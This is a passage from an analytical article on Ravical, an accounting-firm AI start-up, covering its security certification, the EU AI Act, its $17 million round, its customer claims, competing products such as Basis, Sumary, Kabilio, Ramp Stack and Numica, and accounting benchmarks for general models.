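Ravical says it has ISO/IEC 27001:2022 certification "with no non-conformities", meaning the auditors found no requirement that the company failed to meet. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to identify its risks, choose controls such as limits on staff access, and keep checking and improving them. Accredited certification provides independent verification of this management system, according to *What is ISO 27001?* by the law and tax firm Loyens & Loeff.

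The certificate is useful evidence that Ravical takes security seriously, but a certified company can still suffer a break-in. It also doesn't show whether the AI answers questions about dividends correctly. A buyer should ask to see the certificate and check who issued it, when it expires and which parts of the business it covers.

Ravical displays "GDPR Compliant" beside its ISO 27001 certificate, but that certificate doesn't prove compliance with GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Privacy management has a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27701, as Wolters Kluwer's *OneSumX privacy and security certifications* explains. Ravical doesn't list that certification on its security page.

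### What the EU AI Act changed in August

Ravical linked its new controls to the EU AI Act, saying the European Commission's enforcement powers had become active that week. This matches the Act as adopted in 2024, which allowed the Commission to fine suppliers of general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026. Those powers are aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so an accounting firm that uses Ravical doesn't face Commission fines under them.

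The original timetable also set that date for duties to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system. The duties probably don't apply to an email that an adviser has read, corrected and sent. They would matter more if a firm let an agent chat with clients directly.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as deciding whether a person gets a loan or a job. Many of these duties were also originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, so a firm should check the current dates.

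Ravical has assessed its own agents as "Limited Risk", subject only to transparency and human-oversight requirements. That rating seems reasonable for drafting emails, though the Act's specific human-oversight requirements apply to high-risk systems. The rating might not hold for every use, because the high-risk list includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A firm that wanted to use AI reports on email to rate individual advisers should get legal advice first.

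## 29 October 2026: the $17 million round

About three months after the August update, Ravical announced that it had raised $17 million from four investors. MMC Ventures led the round. Lakestar and Pitchdrive, which had invested in 2025, put in more money, and Shapers invested for the first time.

### The terms and the total

Ravical plans to grow in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, expand across the rest of Europe and launch in the United States. It had three core markets in August, and Germany is probably the one added since, because the customers Ravical names publicly are all Belgian, Dutch or British.

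There is little reason to doubt the round, although TrustList's *Ravical raises $17m to spread accounting firms' expertise with AI*, a business directory's summary of the company's own release, is marked "Not yet independently verified". Pitchdrive's *Stories*, the investor's own news page, lists an article on "Doubling down on Ravical" from the same day, and a partner at MMC commented on the deal to the press. MMC's role as lead investor is also mildly encouraging, because a lead investor usually negotiates the share price and MMC probably had no earlier stake to protect, as it was not among the backers named in 2025.

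Umesh reports that Ravical has raised $25 million to date. TrustList left this total out because it had appeared only in the trade press. Lerner (2025), in *Agentic AI Software Co. Ravical Gets Pre-Seed Funding*, converted the €7.3 million pre-seed round to $8.2 million at the time. Adding the $17 million round gives $25.2 million, which is consistent with the reported total.

$8.2 million + $17 million = $25.2 million

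The two known rounds therefore account for the whole total, which leaves no room for a third of any size.

How long the new money lasts depends mostly on hiring. If Ravical employed 50 people at an average cost of $150,000 a year each, including taxes and office space, it would spend $7.5 million a year on them. The $17 million would then last about two years and three months, assuming customers' fees covered only the cost of running the AI. An American launch would shorten this, because Ravical would have to pay for sales staff, connections to American bookkeeping software, and coverage of state and federal tax before many customers signed up.

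### Who should control the AI?

"Every firm will use AI, so the real question is who controls it," Joris Van Der Gucht said in a statement that Umesh quotes. He also repeated his argument that separate assistants improve the employee but not the firm. Ravical had made the same argument in an invitation to a demonstration for British and Irish firms.

Control is a stronger argument for shared AI than the promise of extra income. If Anna answers the joinery company's question with her own chatbot, the partners may never learn that she used AI, which accounts she gave it or what answer she got, and then they can't correct how she uses it. A shared system can record all of this. Ravical also offers to show a firm's board how much each office uses the AI, what it costs and what it brings in.

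Some customers say Ravical's software checks every file, which would be hard to match with separate assistants because a busy adviser would have to remember to ask for each check. In a testimonial on Ravical's home page, Jurka Vanthournout, chief executive of the Belgian firm Titeca, says senior review used to depend on how many files one person could get through, and that every file now gets the same level of review in every office. Sijbrand Stevens, a partner at the Dutch firm WEA Gouda, says the software checks each file against the firm's standard and points reviewers to what needs attention. Neither gives a count of mistakes found or missed.

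Another testimonial on the same page fits the argument less well. Kimberley Cabo, a director at the Belgian firm Mondriaan, now thinks of Ravical as "a personal assistant, really". Cabo also uses it to search the firm's whole client portfolio, so the software can serve as both a personal assistant and a shared system. But the advisers in Ravical's June survey gained almost entirely from single emails and analyses, which suggests that many customers were still using the shared system much as they would a separate assistant.

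Van Der Gucht's question has a third possible answer, because some of the control passes to Ravical. An adviser with a separate chatbot can switch to another one in an afternoon, but a firm that had built 40 workflows over three years would find it harder to leave if Ravical raised its price. The firm could probably copy the written instructions, but it would have to rebuild the triggers and the connections to its bookkeeping software, and it might lose the record of past approvals.

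Ravical's value-based fee adds to the problem, because a firm could pay more if its own partner wrote a very good workflow. Before signing, a firm should settle whether it can export its workflows and logs, and who decides how much value the software has created.

### What counts as a customer?

Ravical's claim to have more than 100 firms is worded differently in different places. Stanciuc reports that they "now use the platform", TrustList that they "build on" it, and Ravical's home page says that they "trust" it. None of these wordings means that all the firms pay. A firm where one partner is trying out the Outlook add-in could count as one customer, the same as a firm with 80 advisers who use the software daily. It is also unclear whether Ravical counts a group with several offices once or several times.

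At least some of the firms are active users, since 21 of them answered the June survey. Ravical names 12 on its home page.

| Country | Firms Ravical names |
|---|---|
| Belgium | ACS, liberoo, Mondriaan, Titeca, V&M |
| Netherlands | Facet, Hein Koning, Steens & Partners, WEA Gouda |
| UK | Barrons, Blick Rothenberg, Gascoynes |
| Germany | None |

One of the 12 is doubtful. Ravical credits the Steens & Partners testimonial to Joeri Adriaens but describes Adriaens elsewhere on the page as a partner at liberoo, so one of the two credits may be a mistake.

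Nine of the 12 firms are Belgian or Dutch, but the share among all of Ravical's customers may differ, because the company may have had more time to collect testimonials from its earliest users. TrustList notes that Ravical hasn't said how many customers it has outside those two countries. The largest gap is Germany, which Ravical calls a main market but where it names no customers.

The growth still looks healthy. By May 2025 Ravical had run ten pilots, not all of them with accountants. If all ten firms stayed, the company added about 90 more in 17 months, or roughly five a month. Silverfin had just over 400 customers at three years old. To match that by February 2028, Ravical would need to add about 19 firms a month.

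Income is also hard to estimate from a customer count. Silverfin's average annual income per customer was about €6,000 early on and about €40,000 later. At those rates, 100 paying customers would bring Ravical between €600,000 and €4 million a year.

Umesh quotes MMC partner Mina Samaan calling Ravical's 100 customer firms "the clearest sign yet that the profession is starting to change". The UK and Germany alone have about 94,000 accounting firms and tax practices. Even if all of Ravical's customers were in those two countries, they would be about one in 940, though probably larger than average. ICAEW found that most chartered accountants use AI weekly, which is unrelated to Ravical and a much clearer sign of change.

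### What Ravical hasn't disclosed

Private start-ups rarely publish their finances, so Ravical's silence on most of these points is normal, but it limits what outsiders can conclude from the round.

| Not disclosed | Closest public information |
|---|---|
| Valuation | The $17 million raised |
| Revenue and losses | None |
| Prices | Fees depend on the value the software creates |
| Staff numbers | 15 people in May 2025 |
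| Paying customers | More than 100 firms on the platform |
| Customers by country | 12 firms named on the home page |
| Customer retention | None |

The amount raised gives only a rough idea of the valuation. If the investors received a fifth of the company, which would be fairly ordinary for a seed round, the whole company would be worth $85 million including the new money. If they received a quarter, it would be worth $68 million.

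Retention would be the most useful figure for judging the product, because a firm that renews after a full year has seen the bill and the results and decided to pay again. Suppose Ravical starts a year with 100 customers and signs up another 60. It ends the year with 150 if 10 of the original customers leave, or 120 if 40 leave.

Ravical may not know much about this yet. Most of the advisers in its June survey were recent users, and a firm that signed a one-year Workspace contract at launch will not have to decide on renewal until May 2027.

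Some of the other missing information may be available sooner, because Belgian companies must file annual accounts with the National Bank of Belgium. These accounts normally include staff numbers, though small companies can leave out their revenue.

### Will accounting follow law?

Stanciuc quotes Samaan as saying, "Accounting hasn't had its Harvey or Legora moment yet." Harvey, an American company, and Legora, a Swedish one, both sell AI to law firms. Samaan means that most AI start-ups in accounting build tools for a single task or workflow, while Ravical aims to cover a whole firm, as Harvey and Legora do.

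Samaan has a financial interest in the comparison, because MMC's shares in Ravical become more valuable if other investors believe it. The sums in legal AI are much larger. Stanciuc links to a report on a Legora fundraising at a $10 billion valuation, more than 100 times the $85 million in the example above. But a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so Legora's is weak evidence that AI has already changed how lawyers work.

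Law and accounting firms both traditionally sell trained people's time by the hour. In both, junior staff prepare drafts, partners review them, and the firm answers to the client for mistakes. Both also hold confidential files and depend on know-how that can leave with one person. A law firm's best drafter may retire, and so may an accounting firm's only inheritance tax specialist, so the case for capturing that person's method applies equally to both.

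The clients are different, at least in the parts of each profession that matter here. Large law firms advise big companies on deals and disputes, where a fee can run into millions. Ravical's usual customers serve SMEs. (There are exceptions in both directions, such as a high-street solicitor who handles house sales or a large accounting firm that audits multinationals.)

This affects how much a software company can charge. Suppose AI saves an accountant and a corporate lawyer 170 hours each a year, the figure calculated earlier from Ravical's survey. The accountant bills £100 an hour and the lawyer £500, and each firm would pay a tenth of what the saved time is worth.

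| | Accountant | Corporate lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 170 hours | £17,000 | £85,000 |
| Price of the software per year | £1,700 | £8,500 |
| Users needed for £100 million in yearly sales | About 59,000 | About 12,000 |

Germany has just under 90,000 tax advisers. At these prices, a company selling to accountants would need the equivalent of two-thirds of them as customers to match the sales a legal AI company could get from 12,000 lawyers. Ravical could do better if its software brings in new advisory work and it receives a share of the fees, which is the aim of its pricing.

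Accounting has an advantage because its work repeats so often. A company may sell a subsidiary once in ten years, but it files accounts and a tax return every year, as do its accounting firm's other 599 clients. The firm can therefore reuse a good workflow hundreds of times, and it already has up-to-date figures to search for the next piece of advice. Corporate lawyers also reuse contracts and clauses, but they seldom have a full set of current figures for every client they have advised.

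National rules are a bigger obstacle for Ravical. Law is national too, but companies in different countries often choose English or New York law for a large contract, so a legal AI product that handles those two systems well can be useful in many places. A Dutch bakery can't choose to pay its VAT under English rules. Ravical has to learn each country's taxes separately and keep up when they change. A German firm can also learn little from Ravical's good record in Belgium about the quality of the answers it will get. Silverfin overcame a similar problem. More than 1,000 firms in 18 countries now use it, according to Ravical's figures in TrustList, but it has been in business since 2013.

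Accounting firms also differ from law firms in that their most important information is in bookkeeping and tax programs owned by other companies. Much of a lawyer's work is in documents and emails, which a language model can read once the firm gives it access. Ravical's software works on top of the accounting programs, so a firm doesn't have to move years of records to a new system. But Ravical has to maintain a connection to each program, and an owner such as Visma could restrict access.

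Samaan's comparison is therefore more convincing as a description of the product than as a guide to its potential income. Accounting firms may well want one AI system for the whole firm, as some law firms do, but Ravical will probably need many more customers than a legal AI company to earn as much.

Ravical also has competition for the role. On 10 November, twelve days after Ravical's announcement, the Copenhagen-founded company Sumary announced a $25 million seed round for its own AI accounting platform (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sumary raises $25M in what it calls Europe's largest accounting seed round*). That is about as much as Ravical has raised since it was founded. In late November, Ravical still gave its customer count as "100+".

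## 2026: competing products and companies that buy accounting firms

In the twelve days after Ravical's announcement, four other companies that use AI for accounting or tax work announced funding: Kabilio and Numica on 5 November, and Sumary and Blue J on 10 November. Kabilio and Sumary sell agents that do an accounting firm's recurring work, and Blue J sells tax research. Numica buys accounting firms and runs them on its own AI.

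A firm considering Ravical could instead choose one of these, a tool from a finance-software company, or a company subscription to Claude or ChatGPT. The choice affects who owns the firm's methods, who checks the work, how the supplier makes money and how hard it would be to leave.

### Agents that do the recurring work

Basis, the best-funded company of this kind, raised $100 million in February 2026, nearly six times Ravical's seed round. Bloomberg Tax's *AI-for-Accounting Startup Basis Hits $1.15 Billion Valuation* (2026) says Basis was founded in 2023. Its agents work on bookkeeping, tax and audit tasks for hours at a time, then return the finished work for an accountant to review.

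Basis says it works with about 30% of the top 25 accounting firms, which would be seven or eight firms, but doesn't say how much of their work its agents do. It has also demonstrated an agent completing a whole US partnership tax return by itself, though one successful return isn't enough to establish an error rate. Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm owns shares in Basis, claims that it makes firms 20% to 50% more efficient.

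Sumary's software handles the monthly close, VAT returns and year-end preparation, and an accountant signs off each step. The company told Stanciuc that after three months, firms spend 75% less time on a VAT return and 50% less on a monthly close. If the invented firm prepared quarterly VAT returns for 200 clients, and each return took three hours, it would save 1,800 hours a year. That is slightly more than the 1,700 hours its ten advisers would save at the rate Ravical's users reported. The time would also be easier to use, because each return would free more than two hours at once instead of a few minutes between emails.

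These are Sumary's own figures, but a firm could check them against its timesheets after one quarter. That is a big advantage over software that promises more advisory work, because those results may take a year to appear and have several possible causes.

The main weakness is that a rival firm can buy Sumary too, and both may then charge less for a VAT return. Preparing returns faster also doesn't help the firm identify which clients need a succession plan.

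Kabilio, from Barcelona, started with bookkeeping for Spanish firms. Its customer base grew from about 100 accounting firms to nearly 500 in a year, according to *Barcelona’s Kabilio raises €10M to bring AI agents to accounting firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is more than 30 new firms a month, compared with roughly five for Ravical, though Kabilio's customers may be much smaller. Its software reads invoices, suggests how to record them and matches them to bank payments. A new agent, which entered testing in November, will also chase missing documents by email or WhatsApp. The accountant decides how much the agent may do alone for each client.

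Chasing missing documents could also make advice more accurate. If the café owner from earlier forgets to send in supplier invoices, Ravical's agents might raise a false alarm about cash, while Kabilio's would ask for the invoices.

Kabilio also has a product that lets clients send invoices and watch their cash flow in the same system as their accountant. Kabilio plans to let the agent answer owners' everyday tax questions, within limits the accountant sets. The owner of the joinery company could then ask about the van without going to ChatGPT. But a firm whose clients all send their invoices through Kabilio would find it hard to leave, because it would have to persuade them to move too. Sumary should be easier to drop, since it works with each client's existing bookkeeping system.

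In its announcement, Basis doesn't give prices or say who owns what its agents learn about a firm's clients. A firm should settle both points in its contract, whichever of the three it chooses.

### How Ramp stores a firm's procedures

Ramp, an American company that sells business cards and bill-payment software, launched Stack for accounting firms in June 2026. Of the products here, Stack is the most similar to Ravical's in how it stores a firm's know-how. According to Accounting Today's *Ramp launches Stack for accounting firms*, a firm's procedures go into editable documents called "Skills". Each Skill explains how to approach a task, which data to use and how to present the result. Stack comes with Skills for common bookkeeping tasks, and a firm can change these or write its own.

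For example, a firm might have a Skill for recording wages, with instructions to split the cost between departments. When an accountant assigns the task for a bakery with two shops, the agent loads the Skill and its stored notes on the bakery. It fetches the payroll report, asks about anything unclear and proposes a plan. After the accountant approves it, the agent prepares the calculation and drafts the bookkeeping entry for a second approval.

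The agent then updates its notes on the bakery for next month, perhaps recording that the Saturday staff work in both shops. If it has learned something that might apply to other clients, it can suggest a change to the Skill, which the firm accepts or rejects.

Ravical hasn't explained how its own software makes this distinction. In Ramp's design, the printing company director's inheritance would go in the notes on that client, and a rule to check a company's cash before recommending a dividend would go in the Skill. A partner could still approve a bad change to a Skill, but no change is made without someone's approval.

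Ramp's descriptions of human review don't quite agree. Accounting Today reports that nothing goes into a client's books without explicit human authorisation, but Ramp's *The question every accountant should ask* gives the example of a monthly entry that "posts to QuickBooks on its own". Both could be true if a firm authorises a recurring entry once, in advance, but later entries might then post without anyone checking them first.

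The Skills are the firm's intellectual property, and other firms can't see them. But owning them doesn't guarantee that the firm can easily switch to another product. Ramp's support page, *Stack for bookkeeping*, doesn't explain how to export anything. A firm could probably copy the text of its Skills in a day, but the notes on several hundred clients would take longer to move, and another product might not be able to use them.

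Ramp measures usage in credits, and more complex requests use more of them. This is easier to audit than a fee based on the value Ravical creates, because an accounting firm can see its usage on a dashboard. But the firm uses credits whether or not a client pays for the work.

An established supplier's biggest advantage is that it already has customers. Ramp says it partners with more than 4,500 accounting firms, including 92 of the 100 largest in the US, though it doesn't say how many use Stack. PYMNTS's *Ramp Courts $150 Billion Accounting Sector With New AI System* quotes Ramp's chief product officer, Geoff Charles, on the company's aim for firms to run "any workflow – tax, audit, advisory" on Stack. Ravical could therefore face a much larger competitor when it launches in the United States.

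Stack's main weakness is how little it covers so far. According to its support page, it supports businesses that use QuickBooks Online, although Ramp's *What's in your Stack?* also lists NetSuite and Sage Intacct among its connections. Stack also can't handle more than one currency, according to the support page, so it wouldn't work for a Belgian printing company that buys paper in dollars.

In Europe, Visma is in a similar position to Ramp because it owns Yuki and Silverfin. If Visma added agents like Ramp's to both products, it wouldn't need another company's permission to read the data in them.

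### Could a firm just use Claude or ChatGPT?

Business versions of Claude and ChatGPT let colleagues share a project's instructions and files. The invented firm could put its checklist for van purchases in a shared project, so Anna and Ben wouldn't have to paste it into each conversation. This removes part of Ravical's objection to separate assistants.

The firm would keep its instructions as ordinary text, which it could take to another assistant. It would also get new models soon after their release. Pricing is also simpler. Anthropic, which makes Claude, charges a fee per user on its usage-based plans for large organisations. If the firm sells £20,000 more tax planning, it owes Anthropic nothing extra for the sale.

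Claude is harder to use for accounting when a firm has many clients. In a testimonial that Ramp chose, Jay Wilmouth, an accountant at Sandbox, says that changing clients in Claude meant resetting the QuickBooks connection and explaining the context again. He also had to post each entry by hand. If switching took two minutes per client, a firm with 600 clients would spend 20 hours switching each time it checked them all.

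Somebody at the firm would have to maintain the shared project, decide who approves which answers and notice when colleagues start using their own versions. A firm of eight people can probably manage this informally, but at a firm with several offices it would be part of someone's job, and a specialist product might be cheaper.

### Buying the firm instead

Numica, a New York company, buys small accounting firms from owners who want to retire. It raised $21 million in equity and debt, and will spend most of it on buying more firms. By early November it had bought seven firms with about 6,000 clients in total, according to *Meet the AI company retiring your CPA* (Gioino, 2026). The staff stay, and the former owner can stay part-time for up to four years. Numica's software records transactions, prepares accounts and fills in tax returns. Accountants check the results, and a certified public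 accountant (CPA) reviews and signs the final work.

Buying firms appeals to Numica because it keeps the whole gain. *Numica raises $21M to buy accounting firms from retiring US owners* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the profit margin at Numica's first firm rose from 37% to 52% in two months. At the invented firm, with £1.4 million of income, a rise of 15 percentage points would be worth £210,000 a year. A software supplier that charged a tenth of the gain would receive £21,000.

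Numica gives this figure for only one of its seven firms, and two months is a short time. If income stayed the same, the firm's costs fell by about a quarter. AI may not explain the whole drop, because Numica also took over billing, hiring and computer systems. Numica expects the margin to reach 70%, which would mean cutting the original costs by more than half. It's hard to see how it could do this while keeping all the staff, unless they take on many more clients.

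Owners have a good reason to sell, though. Numica's chief executive, Slava Orekoff, estimates that baby boomers own about half of America's 87,000 small accounting firms and will retire within five to seven years. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the shortage of successors is real. Gioino reports that US accounting degrees fell by 6.6% in the 2023–24 school year, and the recent rise in enrolment will take years to produce experienced accountants. Germany's ageing sole practitioners have a similar problem, though rules on who may own a practice could make Numica's approach harder to copy there.

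The main weakness of buying firms is that it is slow and expensive. Numica bought seven in about 17 months, while Kabilio signed up nearly 400 in a year. Numica also takes on the firms' debts, staff and responsibility for wrong tax returns, most of which a software supplier leaves with its customers.

The former owner can't switch suppliers, because Numica owns the firm, including whatever the software has learned from its staff. Clients can leave, but they may not know of any reason to object. Numica tells them about the sale, and many states require their consent, but it generally doesn't tell them that AI does much of the work. Orekoff compares this to using a calculator or Excel. The comparison is weak, because Excel doesn't decide whether a payment to a garage was for a repair or a new van.

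The table compares the four approaches.

| | Who keeps the know-how | Who reviews the work | How the supplier earns | If the firm wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis, Kabilio, Sumary | Unclear | The firm's accountants | Fees; terms unclear | Probably hardest with Kabilio if clients use it too |
| Ramp Stack | The firm owns its Skills | The firm's accountants, possibly in advance for recurring entries | Usage credits | Skills are easy to copy, client notes less so |
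| Claude, ChatGPT | The firm, in its own instructions | Whoever the firm chooses | Fees per user, plus usage on some plans | Copy the instructions, rebuild the connections |
| Numica | Numica | Accountants at the firms it owns | The firm's profits | The owner has already sold |

### Are most of these point solutions?

Mina Samaan of MMC Ventures said most of the accounting AI start-ups the firm had met were building "point solutions" for a single task or workflow. That description doesn't fit the companies above very well. Basis works across bookkeeping, tax and audit, Sumary covers three of an accounting firm's main recurring jobs, and Kabilio is expanding from bookkeeping into work for the clients themselves.

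Another American company, Accrual, is an even clearer exception. *Accrual Launches AI Agent Platform Arc* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the company's platform as covering tax, audit, client accounting and advisory work. In September, Accrual launched Arc, which handles jobs that don't fit a standard workflow, such as answering a tax notice or preparing for a client meeting. An accountant gives Arc an objective and approves its plan, and the software can combine information from several pieces of client work, according to *Accrual launches Arc AI agent platform for accountants* (Bacudo, 2026).

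Blue J comes closer to Samaan's description because it concentrates on tax. It still raised $176 million at a valuation of more than $700 million, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Blue J raises $176M to put AI agents to work*. A firm may prefer an excellent tax tool to a system that does everything fairly well.

Samaan could still be right about most start-ups, since she was talking about the ones MMC had met, many of which will be too small to make the news. But Ravical has to compete with the successful ones. Her remark that accounting didn't yet have an equivalent of Harvey or Legora is also doubtful. By the time she made it, Basis had been worth over $1 billion for eight months and was working with some of the largest accounting firms.

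Most of these products begin with work the client has already ordered, while Ravical's Workspace looks for advice the client hasn't asked for. Competitors could do the same, because a company whose agents already close a client's books every month has the figures it would need to suggest advice.

### What better general models would do to Ravical

General models are quickly getting better at accounting. The top score on Mercor's bookkeeping test rose from 56.4% in July to 71.5% in November, when Google's Gemini 4 Argon led, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Part of the rise may come from a change in the questions, since the test now has 100 tasks instead of 160.

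AI models still make too many mistakes to work unchecked. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* concludes that AI agents "cannot yet reliably close the books" and complete only a small share of tasks fully on the first try. Each task has about 15 criteria, and the best model misses about four on average.

Ramp's own comparison suggests a specialist product can help. Stack scored 10.1 percentage points higher than Claude Code running Opus 5, and 31.7 points higher than OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp helped build the benchmark that supplied 160 of the 172 tasks, and based the other 12 on its customers' work. Both rival models now have newer versions. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of Ramp's instructions and connections from the effect of the model Stack uses, so it can't show how much a firm would gain by adding Stack to the model it already has.

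Even if the 10-point lead is accurate, it is smaller than the rise in the top score between July and November. A specialist supplier can adopt the new models too and may keep its lead for a while. But the lead has to shrink eventually, because once a general model meets 95% of the criteria, no product can beat it by more than five points on the same tasks.

Ravical would then have to justify its price with other features, such as its connections to bookkeeping systems, its records of who approved what, and its searches of the whole client base. Better models should make those searches more useful. If an agent correctly recognises a director's loan recorded under "other receivables", the firm misses fewer affected clients and wastes less time on false alarms. Ravical can also choose between models, which has some value because Mercor found that even the top model fails tasks that lower-ranked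 ones solve. Sumary already tests models to pick the best one for each task.

Better models make the simpler parts of the product easier to replace, such as the single emails and analyses that Ravical's users gained most from in June. A shared project in Claude or ChatGPT can already do much of that work. If most customers still use Ravical mainly for that work when their contracts come up for renewal, some will probably decide that a general assistant is good enough.
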